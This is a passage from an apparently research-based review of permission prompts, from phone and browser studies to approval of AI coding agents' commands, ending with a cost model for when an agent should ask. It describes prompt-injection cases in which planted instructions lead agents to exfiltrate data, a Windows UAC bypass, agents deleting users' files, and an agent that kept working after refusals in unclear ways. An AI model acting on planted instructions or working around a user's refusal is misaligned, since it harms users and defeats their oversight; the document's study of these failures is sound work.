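Wijesekera and colleagues call people "Defaulters" if they allowed or refused more than 90 percent of requests, whatever the circumstances. They made up 53 percent of the participants. "Contextuals" varied their answers depending on the request. Overall, prediction had an error rate of about 3 percent, compared with 15 percent for asking once, and on average it needed only nine questions to reach its best accuracy. But much of that success came from Defaulters, whose next answer was easy to guess after the first six. Prediction was least accurate for Contextuals. It cut their errors by 43 percent but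 still got about one decision in five wrong.

The third row of the table also casts doubt on the 2015 result. Distinguishing visible from invisible uses had seemed to raise agreement from 51 to 84 percent, but in the larger study, asking a separate question for each brought no improvement. The later figures deserve more weight because the earlier ones relied on repeated judgments that happened to occur in a survey of 36 people. Visibility did affect how Contextuals answered, but a simple rule about it wasn't enough to predict their answers.

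Even a classifier that is 97 percent accurate would make frequent mistakes, because apps in the study used a sensitive permission about every six seconds. If the errors were evenly spread, the phone would make a wrong decision about every three minutes. The owner can correct a wrong refusal later, but she can't take back a location that an app has already sent. For ten of the 131 people, the classifier still had low confidence in about a sixth of its decisions. Asking them about all of those would have meant constant prompts again, so the researchers suggested limiting the prompts and accepting more errors.

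A deeper problem with the training data is that the participants knew their answers would have no effect on the phone, and they refused far more often than people do when a refusal has consequences. The classifier therefore learned what people say they want, and they might not be happy with a phone that acted on it.

*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) tested an assistant that changed real settings on the phones of 72 people. The assistant was meant to spare people the chore of choosing every setting themselves. The team's poster, *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, estimates that someone with 50 apps that each want two or three permissions has 100 or more settings to choose. The assistant asks the user a few questions, assigns them to a profile of people with similar preferences, and recommends settings that suit the profile. An earlier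 draft, *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, describes a first field study in which 84 Android users supplied the preferences behind the recommendations.

People adopted 78.7 percent of the recommendations, but some may have accepted a setting simply because the assistant proposed it, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. To check, Liu and colleagues sent daily reminders to review the settings. Participants engaged with the reminders but changed only 5.1 percent of the settings they had adopted, which is fairly good evidence that the recommendations suited them. Still, the assistant shares the main weakness of asking at first use. It sets one answer for each app and permission, so it can't allow an app to read a location at noon and refuse it at midnight.

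A classifier that predicts someone's permission choices from their behavior needs a record of that behavior, and collecting it can itself compromise their privacy. Brandão, Mendes and Vilela (2022), in *Prediction of Mobile App Privacy Preferences with User Profiles via Federated Learning*, trained one while keeping the data on each phone, and it performed about as well as predictors trained on pooled data. *SmarPer* (2017) added a third answer besides yes and no, which gives the app partial information, and people chose it for almost a third of decisions.

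### From apps to agents

The finding about expectations probably applies best to agents. Dana has asked for old files to be deleted, so a request to delete some won't surprise her, but a request to open the payroll folder should. The finding about explanations is harder to apply, because a developer writes one text for all users, whereas an agent can write a new reason for every request. If a planted instruction has misled the agent, that reason may be false even though it is fluent and specific.

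"Don't ask again" applies one answer to later uses that it may not fit, and this is as much a problem for an agent as for an app. On a phone, visibility gives at least a hint of which uses people will mind. It helps little with Dana's agent, because she handed over the task so she could do something else, and she sees almost nothing the agent does.

Predicting a user's permission choices is riskier for agents than for phones. The classifier is meant to reproduce the user's answers, so if she approves everything without reading, a perfectly accurate classifier will approve everything too. On a phone, the usual harm is that an app gets data it shouldn't have, whereas Dana's agent could delete the only copy of a file. Wijesekera and colleagues also assumed that no app would adapt to get around the classifier, which is unsafe to assume for agents because of prompt injection. Researchers have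 since tried to predict users' choices for agents as well.

The largest difference between Android apps and agents is that an app had a fixed set of permissions with fixed names, while an agent chooses its actions as it goes. A classifier could learn so much from a dozen answers because apps used the same few permissions over and over. Two of an agent's actions can look almost identical but differ in everything Dana cares about. Changing the number of days in the `find` command from 730 to 7, or pointing it at the backups, makes it a different kind of action. Before a program can reuse her earlier answer, it has to decide whether the new action is the same kind as the old one, which Android's developers had already decided when they defined the permissions.

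## What browser and desktop prompt studies found

Web browsers showed security prompts before smartphones did, and researchers have recorded millions of responses to them. A browser *warning* appears in place of a page that may be dangerous, and the user can leave or continue. *Permission prompts* let users allow or deny a website's request, such as to see their location or send them notifications. Security experts long assumed that people click through both without reading them.

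### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

Much of the evidence for that view came from studies of certificate warnings, also called SSL warnings after the encryption protocol. An encrypted website uses a certificate to prove its identity, and the browser shows a warning when it can't verify the certificate. Someone may be intercepting the connection, or the site's administrator may have let the certificate expire, and the browser usually can't distinguish the two cases.

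In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) showed browser SSL warnings to 100 people who were looking up information online in a laboratory. According to a review of earlier research in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), 90 percent of participants clicked through the warning on their bank's website in Firefox 2 and in Internet Explorer 7, and 55 percent did so in Firefox 3. On a university library's website, where they had less to lose, the figures were 95, 100 and 60 percent. *Browser SSL warnings shown to be ineffective*, an iTnews report, quotes a sweeping conclusion from Lorrie Faith Cranor, one of the researchers: "People don't read warnings and don't understand them when they do read them."

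Yet the same figures showed that design mattered. Firefox 2 had put its warning in a dialog box. Firefox 3's redesigned warning was harder to get past, and the share of people who continued to their bank's website was 35 percentage points lower.

### What people did on their own computers

Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings in May and June 2013, using reports that Firefox and Chrome collect from consenting users. Besides certificate warnings, they counted warnings about sites that spread malicious software (malware) and sites that impersonate others to steal passwords (phishing). The table gives the *click-through rate*, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue.

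| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings. The Firefox certificate figure is the least certain because it comes from about 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions of the browser, while the Chrome certificate figure comes from almost 17 million.

The laboratory setting explains part of the disagreement with the earlier study. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, 80 percent of participants using Firefox clicked through the warning on their bank's site, but 46 percent of the participants said afterwards that they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. A 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues also supports this explanation. Just over half of its participants clicked through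 a warning at a bank's site, but only 36 percent did so among those who were logging in with their own passwords and so had something to lose.

The two studies also looked at different warnings. Mozilla had reworded the Firefox warning by 2013, and the laboratory study hadn't covered malware or phishing. Browsers identify malware and phishing sites from a list that is almost never wrong, so users have good reason to believe those warnings, whereas many certificate warnings are false alarms. Some of the field data did match the laboratory results. Users clicked through Chrome's certificate warning 70 percent of the time, which is about as high as the rates for the warnings that Sunshine and colleagues had tested.

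### Two browsers, one kind of warning

Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once whether to bypass a browser warning, and that extra clicks seldom change their minds. Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings, which took one click, about twice as often as Firefox users, who needed three. But people also got past Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. Of those who made the first two clicks on Firefox's certificate warning, 84 percent made the third.

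Another explanation is the way warnings are counted. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site's certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who sees warnings on two sites. She leaves the first site, but ignores the warning on the second and visits it nine times. Her click-through rate is 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome, although she behaved identically in both. Comparing approval rates for agents can mislead in the same way. If one product stores "don't ask again" and another doesn't, the second will record many more approvals from an equally careful user.

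Repeated warnings may also have worn Chrome's users down. They clicked through the most common certificate error, a certificate from an unknown issuer, 82 percent of the time, and half of those who saw it decided within about 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates were rarer, and people took longer over them and clicked through 57 percent of the time. An expired certificate often blocks a site that worked the week before, so the warning may have surprised people, as unexpected requests did in the phone studies.

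Chrome named the specific error in the main text of its warning. Firefox showed it only in the second dialog, where users confirmed at nearly the same rate, between 78 and 88 percent, whatever the error was. This suggests that a detail affects people's decisions only if they see it before deciding. Users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6 percent of warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details.

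Technical skill didn't make people more cautious. Linux users, who are probably more expert than average, clicked through Firefox's phishing warning 35 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for Windows users, even though running Linux doesn't protect against phishing. They may have trusted their own judgment or resented the warning. The first users of coding agents were also mostly programmers, and their expertise doesn't guarantee that they read what they approve.

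### Steering people without informing them

Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) explains that the redesign was meant to help people understand the danger or, failing that, at least get them to turn back. It replaced terms such as "security certificate" with a plain sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. It also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

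In the summer of 2014, researchers showed users of pre-release Chrome four versions of a warning to separate the effect of the words from that of the layout. Each version was shown more than 4,000 times.

| Text | Layout | Users who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone had almost no effect, while the layout nearly doubled the share of people who turned back. After Google released the gray version to everyone, that share rose from 37 to 62 percent. It was still 61 percent several months later, so people weren't just reacting to something new.

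The new text barely improved understanding. The researchers asked separate groups what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email, and gave them two possible answers. Either a hacker might read the email, or the computer might get malware. With the new text, 49 percent chose correctly, up from 38 percent with Chrome's old text but no better than guessing. When the warning concerned a bank's website, most respondents wrongly thought a hacker could also see documents on their computer.

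Felt and colleagues call this technique opinionated design. Cookie banners that highlight "accept" work the same way, but the technique is defensible here because turning back is nearly always the safe choice. An agent's maker can't count on that. If the program highlighted "No" on every deletion, it would steer Dana away from the job she had asked for, and she would soon learn to ignore the highlighting.

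Click counts don't explain why the remaining 38 percent went on. For *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018), Malkin, Egelman, Robert Reeder and others asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users for their reasons just after a real warning had appeared. The reasons were many and varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, accounted for most of the bad decisions. People can be wrong about their own motives, and someone who clicked out of habit may well give a better reason when asked. Still, the answers suggest that many people were weighing factors such as whether they knew the site, even if they did so badly.

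### Windows asks about everything, then about less

User Account Control, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, is closer to an agent's prompts than a browser warning is, because it interrupts people over their own work. Before Vista, most home users ran Windows with administrator rights, so every program they started, including malware, had those rights too. Vista ran programs with ordinary rights and dimmed the screen to ask the user before a program could use administrator rights. Software installations and changes to many of Windows' own settings triggered the prompt.

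Ben Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, published data on Windows Vista's prompts in October 2008 on the company's *Engineering Windows 7* blog. Users saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions when Vista came out and in a third after the first service pack, partly because developers had rewritten their programs to need fewer rights. Windows itself caused about 40 percent of the prompts. Users approved 89 percent of prompts in the original version and 91 percent after the service pack. In one laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why they saw the prompt. Fathi worried that people were answering from habit. The laboratory result makes that likely, though the approval rate alone would not.

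Windows 7 therefore showed fewer prompts. By default, it still prompted when other software requested administrator rights, but no longer when users changed Windows settings themselves. To allow this, Microsoft let some of its own programs obtain those rights without a prompt.

Windows 7 couldn't reliably distinguish a user's action from a program imitating one. Early in 2009, before it was finished, the bloggers Long Zheng and Rafael Rivera published a short script that sent fake keystrokes to the settings panel and switched User Account Control off without a prompt. Microsoft first called this behavior intended, then agreed to have Windows ask before any change to the prompt setting. Another developer, Leo Davidson, showed that malware could insert its code into a program exempt from prompts and gain administrator rights without one. That weakness remained when Windows 7 went on sale. Microsoft's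 Mark Russinovich replied that the prompts had never been a security boundary, and that much of their purpose was to push developers to write software that ran with ordinary rights.

The change was a reasonable response to the complaint about fatigue, since prompts that people approve without knowing why protect them very little. But exempting a trusted program also helps anyone who can control that program. The problem is worse for agents, because an attacker may be able to control one by planting a sentence, without inserting any code.

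### Chrome learns when to ask quietly

Websites overuse permission prompts much as Vista did. Engedy, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *"Shhh...be Quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* that 74 percent of Chrome's permission prompts were requests to send notifications, and that users granted 10 percent of these on desktop computers and 21 percent on Android. They tried a less conspicuous prompt for sites that people nearly always refused, and for people who had refused three times in a row. In a trial, it cut refusals by 22.5 percent on desktop and 30 percent on Android, while the rate of grants fell by 5 percent or less. But the site rule covered at most 3 percent of notification requests, and the repeated-refusal rule covered 14 percent of users.

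Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Interrupt Me*, describe the model that replaced the second rule. It runs on the user's device and predicts whether she will grant a request for notifications or for her location. Its inputs are few:

- the type of permission and whether the device is a computer or a phone;
- how often she granted, refused, dismissed or ignored prompts in the past 28 days, overall and for this permission;
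- how many full prompts she saw in that time;
- whether she clicked or typed just before the request.

The model bases its prediction on the user's habits and on whether the request follows a click, because users are more likely to want a request that does. It has no information about which site is asking or why. A separate list handles the sites with the lowest grant rates. The model is used only if the user has seen at least four full prompts in 28 days, so users who see fewer keep getting the full prompt.

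If the model predicts that the user will refuse, a small label appears beside the address bar and soon shrinks to an icon. For sites on the list, only the icon appears. The user can click it to grant the permission, and if she does nothing, the site doesn't get it.

In a sample of more than 20 million requests from June 2023, the model made the choice for 43 percent of notification requests on desktop computers and quieted 96 percent of those. Users granted only 1 percent of the quieted requests, which gives the model a precision of 99 percent. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because with a desktop grant rate of 10 percent, a program that quieted every notification request would already be right about nine times in ten. The measure also counts a quieted request as correctly handled whenever the user doesn't grant it, even if she never noticed it.

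The survey by Harbach and colleagues suggests that unwanted quieting happens often. Of 13,109 responses from 156 countries, 51 percent came from people who hadn't noticed the quiet prompt. A quarter of those asked said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request, far more than the 1 percent who did. The researchers suggest that people's intentions differ from their behavior. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that many people may not have known how to override the quieting. Only 40 percent had a useful idea of how to do it, and 32 percent said they didn't know. The true rate of unwanted quieting is probably between 1 and 25 percent.

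Even so, 84 percent of those who rated the feature found it at least moderately helpful, and 10 percent felt very or extremely uneasy. The most common reason for unease was wanting more control. But just over 1 percent of the people invited to the survey accepted, so the respondents may not be typical.

When this model is wrong, someone usually misses a news alert, and the site still works without the permission. An agent can less often do its job without the permission it needs. If Dana overlooks a small icon for approving the archiving of the files, her folder stays full.

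### Permissions that expire

Browsers now withdraw some permissions themselves, because a user's reason for granting one may no longer apply. Chrome began automatically removing unused permissions, including camera and location access, in 2023, according to Android Authority's *Here's how Chrome is quietly tackling annoying website notification spam* (2026). In October 2025, Google extended this to notifications from sites the user hadn't visited recently. It did so because users interact with fewer than 1 percent of the notifications they receive, according to its announcement, *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*. Users can restore a permission or, according to Android Authority's *Chrome's got a new trick to spare you from useless notifications* (2025), turn the feature off.

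By August 2026, Chrome was also revoking notification permissions from sites that had repeatedly triggered warnings about suspicious messages, and from networks of sites that coordinated abuse. Together with limits on how fast disruptive sites can send messages, these measures cut notifications on Android by more than seven billion a day in 2026, according to Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026) in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications*. The figure reflects how much unwanted traffic old permissions had let through, but it doesn't separate out any wanted messages that were also lost.

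Other changes limit the original grant or make it easier to put off. Chrome lets people allow a site to use their location, camera or microphone for one visit only. From version 155, its notification prompt on Android no longer blocks the page, and it expires if the user ignores it, as Agarwal and Sartori (2026) explain in *Lighter notification prompts on Android*. They advise sites to ask when the benefit is obvious, such as offering delivery updates just after someone has placed an order. Google's *Chrome 153 beta* describes a camera and microphone button that the browser draws inside the page. The permission prompt appears only after the user clicks it.

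Automatically withdrawing unused permissions would suit an agent's stored rules well. If Dana pressed "don't ask again" for moving files in March and the agent hasn't used the rule since, removing it would mean she answers one extra question in the autumn. But it wouldn't remove a permission that the agent uses every day and shouldn't have.

### When a prompt changed the decision

Prompts worked in these studies when they were rare and gave people information relevant to their choice. Rarity alone wasn't enough, since most Chrome users in 2014 saw at most one certificate warning a month, and the old version still failed to stop most of them. The new layout added the clear message about what to do that the old one lacked, even though few people could have explained the danger. Malware warnings are almost never wrong, so the appearance of one is also useful information. A Vista prompt that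 appeared just after someone had started an installer only confirmed that the installation they wanted was under way.

Marian Harbach surveyed 25,706 desktop Chrome users about permission prompts and found a similar pattern. Most gave a rational reason for their decision, and those who felt the website had provided some context were more likely to allow the request. The link between context and allowing is only a correlation, as it was for the explanations in phone prompts.

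A prompt that asks Dana whether the agent may delete old files fails the second condition, because she has just told it to delete them. She would learn something from a prompt saying that 312 of the files belong to a colleague who opened them last week. The first condition is harder for an agent to meet. A browser can go a month without showing a warning because most pages are safe and it has a list of the unsafe ones, but nobody has compiled a list of the files that Dana's colleagues still need.

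## What people approve when an agent asks

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 percent. Microsoft recorded similar approval rates for Windows Vista. Anthropic suspects that many Claude Code users, like Vista users, click through by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands were probably safe and routine.

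### What an approval rate can show

As with cookie banners, a high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. Suppose Dana answers 1,000 prompts over a few months and ought to refuse 10 of them. That share is a guess, but not a wild one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, and users presumably want many of those. Dana's approval rate is then

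approval rate = 1 − p·c − (1 − p)·f

where *p* is the share of requests she ought to refuse, *c* is the share of those that she does refuse, and *f* is the share of harmless requests she refuses anyway, perhaps because she has changed her mind about the task. Two very different readers can end up with the same rate:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
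| Careful reader | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Inattentive reader | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

The careful reader refuses all ten harmful actions, nine of which the inattentive reader approves. A reader who refused only those ten out of 1,000 requests would approve 99 percent, which is more than Claude Code's users do. A rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 percent could therefore mean either that people had become careless or that the agent had improved.

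Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent. But plans may also deserve more refusals than commands do, because a plan shows how the agent has understood the request. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65 percent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or had changed more than they requested (51 percent). Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer can spot the first two problems in a plan but would struggle to do so in a request to run a single command.

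### One dangerous command per session

To measure *c*, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

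The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic gave the same commands to Claude Code's automated reviewer, which blocked 937, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
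| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers had a miss rate of 86 percent, compared with 11 percent for the reviewer (bottom row). The testers also caught few of the commands the reviewer missed. They refused 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5 percent (middle row). Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the planted prompt at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

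The experiment has other weaknesses. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and in the laboratory studies of certificate warnings, many people clicked through because they felt safe in the lab. Feeling safe would make the testers look more careless than people at their own work, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that one person in seven reads every prompt or that everyone reads one prompt in seven. The remedy would be to have other people do the approving in the first case and to show fewer prompts in the second.

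Anthropic also sells the product, and it published the result in the article announcing that the automated reviewer would become the default. The experiment measured only one kind of error, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for either side of the comparison. The result also doesn't show how the reviewer compares with someone who reads every prompt properly. In its earlier article, Anthropic called the reviewer "arguably a regression" for people who read prompts that way.

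Even so, the experiment is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate is, because every planted command had a known right answer. The artificial setting may have made the testers careless, but even if they had caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still have approved most of them.

Some evidence from real work supports this. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. These users did have something to lose, but they had chosen their own permission mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their projects are riskier.

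### Whether people could have recognized the danger

The testers may not have known that the command was dangerous, or they may not have looked. A browser game gives some idea of which is more likely. Its players approve or refuse an imaginary coding agent's commands against the clock. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's maker analyzed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Players missed a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7 percent of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk.

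About 34 percent of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew to look for them. The players were also volunteers, many of whom had found the game through a programmers' forum, so their score isn't directly comparable to the testers'. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many people who can recognize a destructive command don't notice one when they aren't expecting it. The players' vigilance also led them to refuse 45 percent of requests to delete old build output, a routine chore.

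Other commands give a reader little to recognize. The threat players missed most often in the game was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script a project has stored under the name "analyze". In this case, the script also sent data to an outside server. The agent's log showed this just above the prompt, but 64.7 percent of players approved the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same problem in real incidents. It analyzes 290 reports of agents harming people's files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

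*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts help. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. After reading a planted instruction, the agent copies the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt and made decisions about twelve varied requests, half of them unsafe.

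| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The last change only organized those facts better, and the study was too small to rule out that it had no effect on unsafe approvals. That change made no difference for requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps.

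Better prompts also take longer to answer. At these speeds, Dana would spend 27 minutes on a hundred short prompts and 55 minutes on a hundred of the best ones. Her approval rate would be almost useless for measuring the benefit. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe, then going by the table, she would approve about 91 percent of the short prompts and 85 percent of the best ones, and nearly all of that difference would come from refusing harmless requests. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that people who rarely see an unsafe request may behave differently from their volunteers, for whom half the requests were unsafe.

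### What developers report about themselves

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Eight of them said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the other 107 answered the questions about prompts.

Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Some (31.8 percent) said they look only at one part, such as the file name. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said reading everything would defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

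Requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges made 76.6 percent of people check more closely, and unexpected requests did so for 63.6 percent. Nearly everyone (98.1 percent) was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and about four in five were more willing to grant access when it had clear limits or the agent ran in an isolated environment. If a request didn't fit the task, 67.3 percent were less likely to grant it.

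Many also named permissions they would never give:

- access to sensitive data (61.7 percent);
- access to email or other personal information (58.9 percent);
- an administrator's rights (56.1 percent);
- deletion of files (23.4 percent).

Another 69.2 percent said they were less likely to allow deletion, so Dana's task involves one of the actions that worry developers most. Salerno and colleagues found that people also consider whether they can undo a deletion. One interviewee relied on backups and version control, and preferred to make any justified deletions personally.

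Another interviewee, who had used AI assistants for less than six months, ruled out any changes to configuration: "Any kind of settings, no". They did not want Claude to update anything on the machine, in the project or in the local environment. Since an agent's permission rules are themselves settings, this limit would stop it from changing its own permissions. But the same person admitted to often approving requests without much thought when in a rush, and might well approve a settings change then too. Salerno and colleagues report a similar result in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In their study, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day and explicitly approved most of the out-of-scope actions.

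A refusal doesn't always make clear what the agent may do, either. One practitioner turned down several requests while debugging with Codex, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or another way to do what they had refused. Someone who refuses a command may be rejecting only that command or the whole approach, and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't record which.

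Although 47.7 percent say they read prompts carefully, only 13.6 percent of testers caught a dangerous command. The two figures come from different groups, and a person can read a prompt without seeing the danger. People are also poor judges of how well they check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. In 79 percent of the tasks where participants missed such a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

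Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. People who caught one hidden defect and missed another generally rated themselves as more thorough on the task where they caught it. But people with higher self-ratings weren't measurably more thorough than people with lower ones. So the third of practitioners who say they have become less careful are probably right, but the share who call themselves careful readers is weak evidence of how many actually read carefully.

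Wu and colleagues found that developers who review code carefully often don't apply the same care when approving an agent's actions. Their survey covered seven types of action, from reading secrets to running destructive commands, and 64 percent of developers said they often approve at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agent writes. A developer can inspect finished code at leisure, but to judge a permission request she has to predict what the action will do. Developers who compare the old and new versions of the code line by line less often approved several of the riskiest actions unread.

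Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. People who tick many boxes in one question may also tick many in the next, so the result doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without reading the prompt can also be reasonable. But the result does suggest that warning people about agents won't be enough to make them read the prompts.

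### From approving to interrupting

Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may have moved their attention from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in. The best data on this come from Anthropic's study of autonomy, published in February 2026, which examined how people who had signed up for Claude Code since September 2025 used it as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

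Experienced users also interrupted the agent in more of its turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. Users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, which users who approve every step seldom need to do.

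That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the data. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between September and February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from other users from the start, and Anthropic notes that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask about each action, so everyone began with manual approval and could only reduce it.

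Interruptions also don't serve the same purpose as prompts. According to a model's classification of 500,000 cases, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). The five reasons Anthropic lists don't include preventing damage, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

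Interrupting an agent works best when its work is slow and reversible. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because developers can test and compare the results before releasing them. If Dana watches her agent sort files into an archive, she can stop it after the first wrong folder and move the files back. But the `find` command with its delete option could remove thousands of files before she had time to read the command and stop it.

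## Working out when a question is worth asking

Dana can't stop a deletion that finishes before she has read the command, so if the agent is going to ask her, it has to ask before running the command. Asking takes her time, and each question may leave her less attentive to the next. The agent can use decision theory to weigh these drawbacks against the harm a question might prevent.

### Act, ask or do nothing

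*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) illustrates the basic method with LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment.

Each choice has one value if the user wants the service and another if she doesn't. Horvitz puts these values, called utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

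| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If *q* is the probability that she wants the appointment, the expected utility of asking is 0.85*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*), and the other two rows work the same way. The program picks the option with the highest expected utility. With these numbers, it should do nothing when *q* is below 31 percent, ask between 31 and 82 percent, and act above 82 percent.

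The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted question might have a utility of only 0.5, so asking is best only between 47 and 77 percent. LookOut let people enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

When a program is unsure, Horvitz also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Dana's agent could likewise archive a file it was unsure about instead of deleting it.

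### A rule for permission prompts

LookOut had to guess whether the user wanted anything at all. Dana has already requested a task, so her agent has to judge whether a particular action is part of what she wanted. It also has to allow for her answering carelessly. The calculation needs these quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is unwanted;
- *L*, the loss if an unwanted action runs;
- *d*, the chance that she refuses an unwanted action when asked;
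- *c*, the cost of interrupting her;
- *f*, the chance that she refuses an action she would have wanted;
- *B*, the cost of that mistaken refusal;
- *h*, the harm to her attention for later questions.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p·L*. If it asks, Dana bears *c* and *h* whatever she answers. She also lets an unwanted action through with probability 1 − *d* and blocks a wanted one with probability *f*. The expected cost of asking is therefore *c* + *h* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*f·B*. This is less than *p·L* when

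*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·B* + *h*

The left side is the loss that the question prevents. It depends on *d* as much as on *L*, so asking about a disastrous action prevents no loss if nobody ever refuses it.

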